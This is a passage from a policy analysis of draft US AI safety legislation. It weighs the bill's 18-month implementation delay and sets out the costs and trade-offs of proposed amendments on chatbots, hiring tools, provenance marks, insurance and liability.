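A growth limit does little for near-term victims and could harm some of them. For example, it could delay a new model that might handle conversations about suicide better than the one it replaces. Legislators could reduce this conflict by letting a developer release safety improvements that don't raise the capabilities CAISI is limiting.

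### The 18-month delay

Hashim and colleagues see delay as the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, those measures would begin on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next presidential inauguration. A new administration could then decide how seriously to enforce rules that no company had yet followed. During the 18-month wait, a developer that releases a frontier model every six months would have released two under the old rules and be ready to release a third.

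The delay also means that, for 18 months, the secretary could stop a dangerous model but would have no evaluators inside the company to identify it. Officials would have to rely on voluntary testing, whistleblowers and whatever incident reports other laws require. Some delay is sensible because CAISI has to hire evaluators and write standards, but courts could apply the liability clause right away.

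The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill in the next one, which will delay it further.

### Amendments and their costs

Three amendments would widen the reach of the 2023 framework, which is still a useful model for a joint bill:

- **List hiring tools and companion chatbots as high-risk uses.** On the assumptions above, deciding 3,000 more applications a year would take 750 examiners. At $250,000 each, they would cost almost $190 million a year.
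- **Make social networks keep and display provenance marks.** This would help voters more than marking alone. Platforms would have to pay for the work, and some viewers might become too trusting of fakes that carry no mark.
- **Require companion-chatbot companies to carry $100 million of insurance before they accept children.** If the premium were $1 million a year, it would take 0.5% of revenue from the invented company, which earns $200 million, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $2 million.

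The SAFE AI Act needs different changes:

- **Add self-harm conversations and sexual images of real people to the evaluators' tests.** Two more evaluators at each of six developers would cost $3 million a year. Some releases would take longer, and testers would need a legal exemption to test fully for sexual images of children.
- **Let children who use a chatbot sue its developer for failing to take reasonable precautions.** Developers would probably respond by checking ages, so many adults would lose some privacy.
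- **Start liability and incident reporting when the bill becomes law.** Developers would have to work with temporary reporting rules, and the first judges would have no federal safety standard to consult.
- **Add bias audits for hiring tools, whatever the size of the model.** This would fill the largest gap in the table, but it would need separate staff, data and tests. It would also bring in employers as opponents and might cost the bill its only Republican sponsor, so a separate bill is probably the better place for it.
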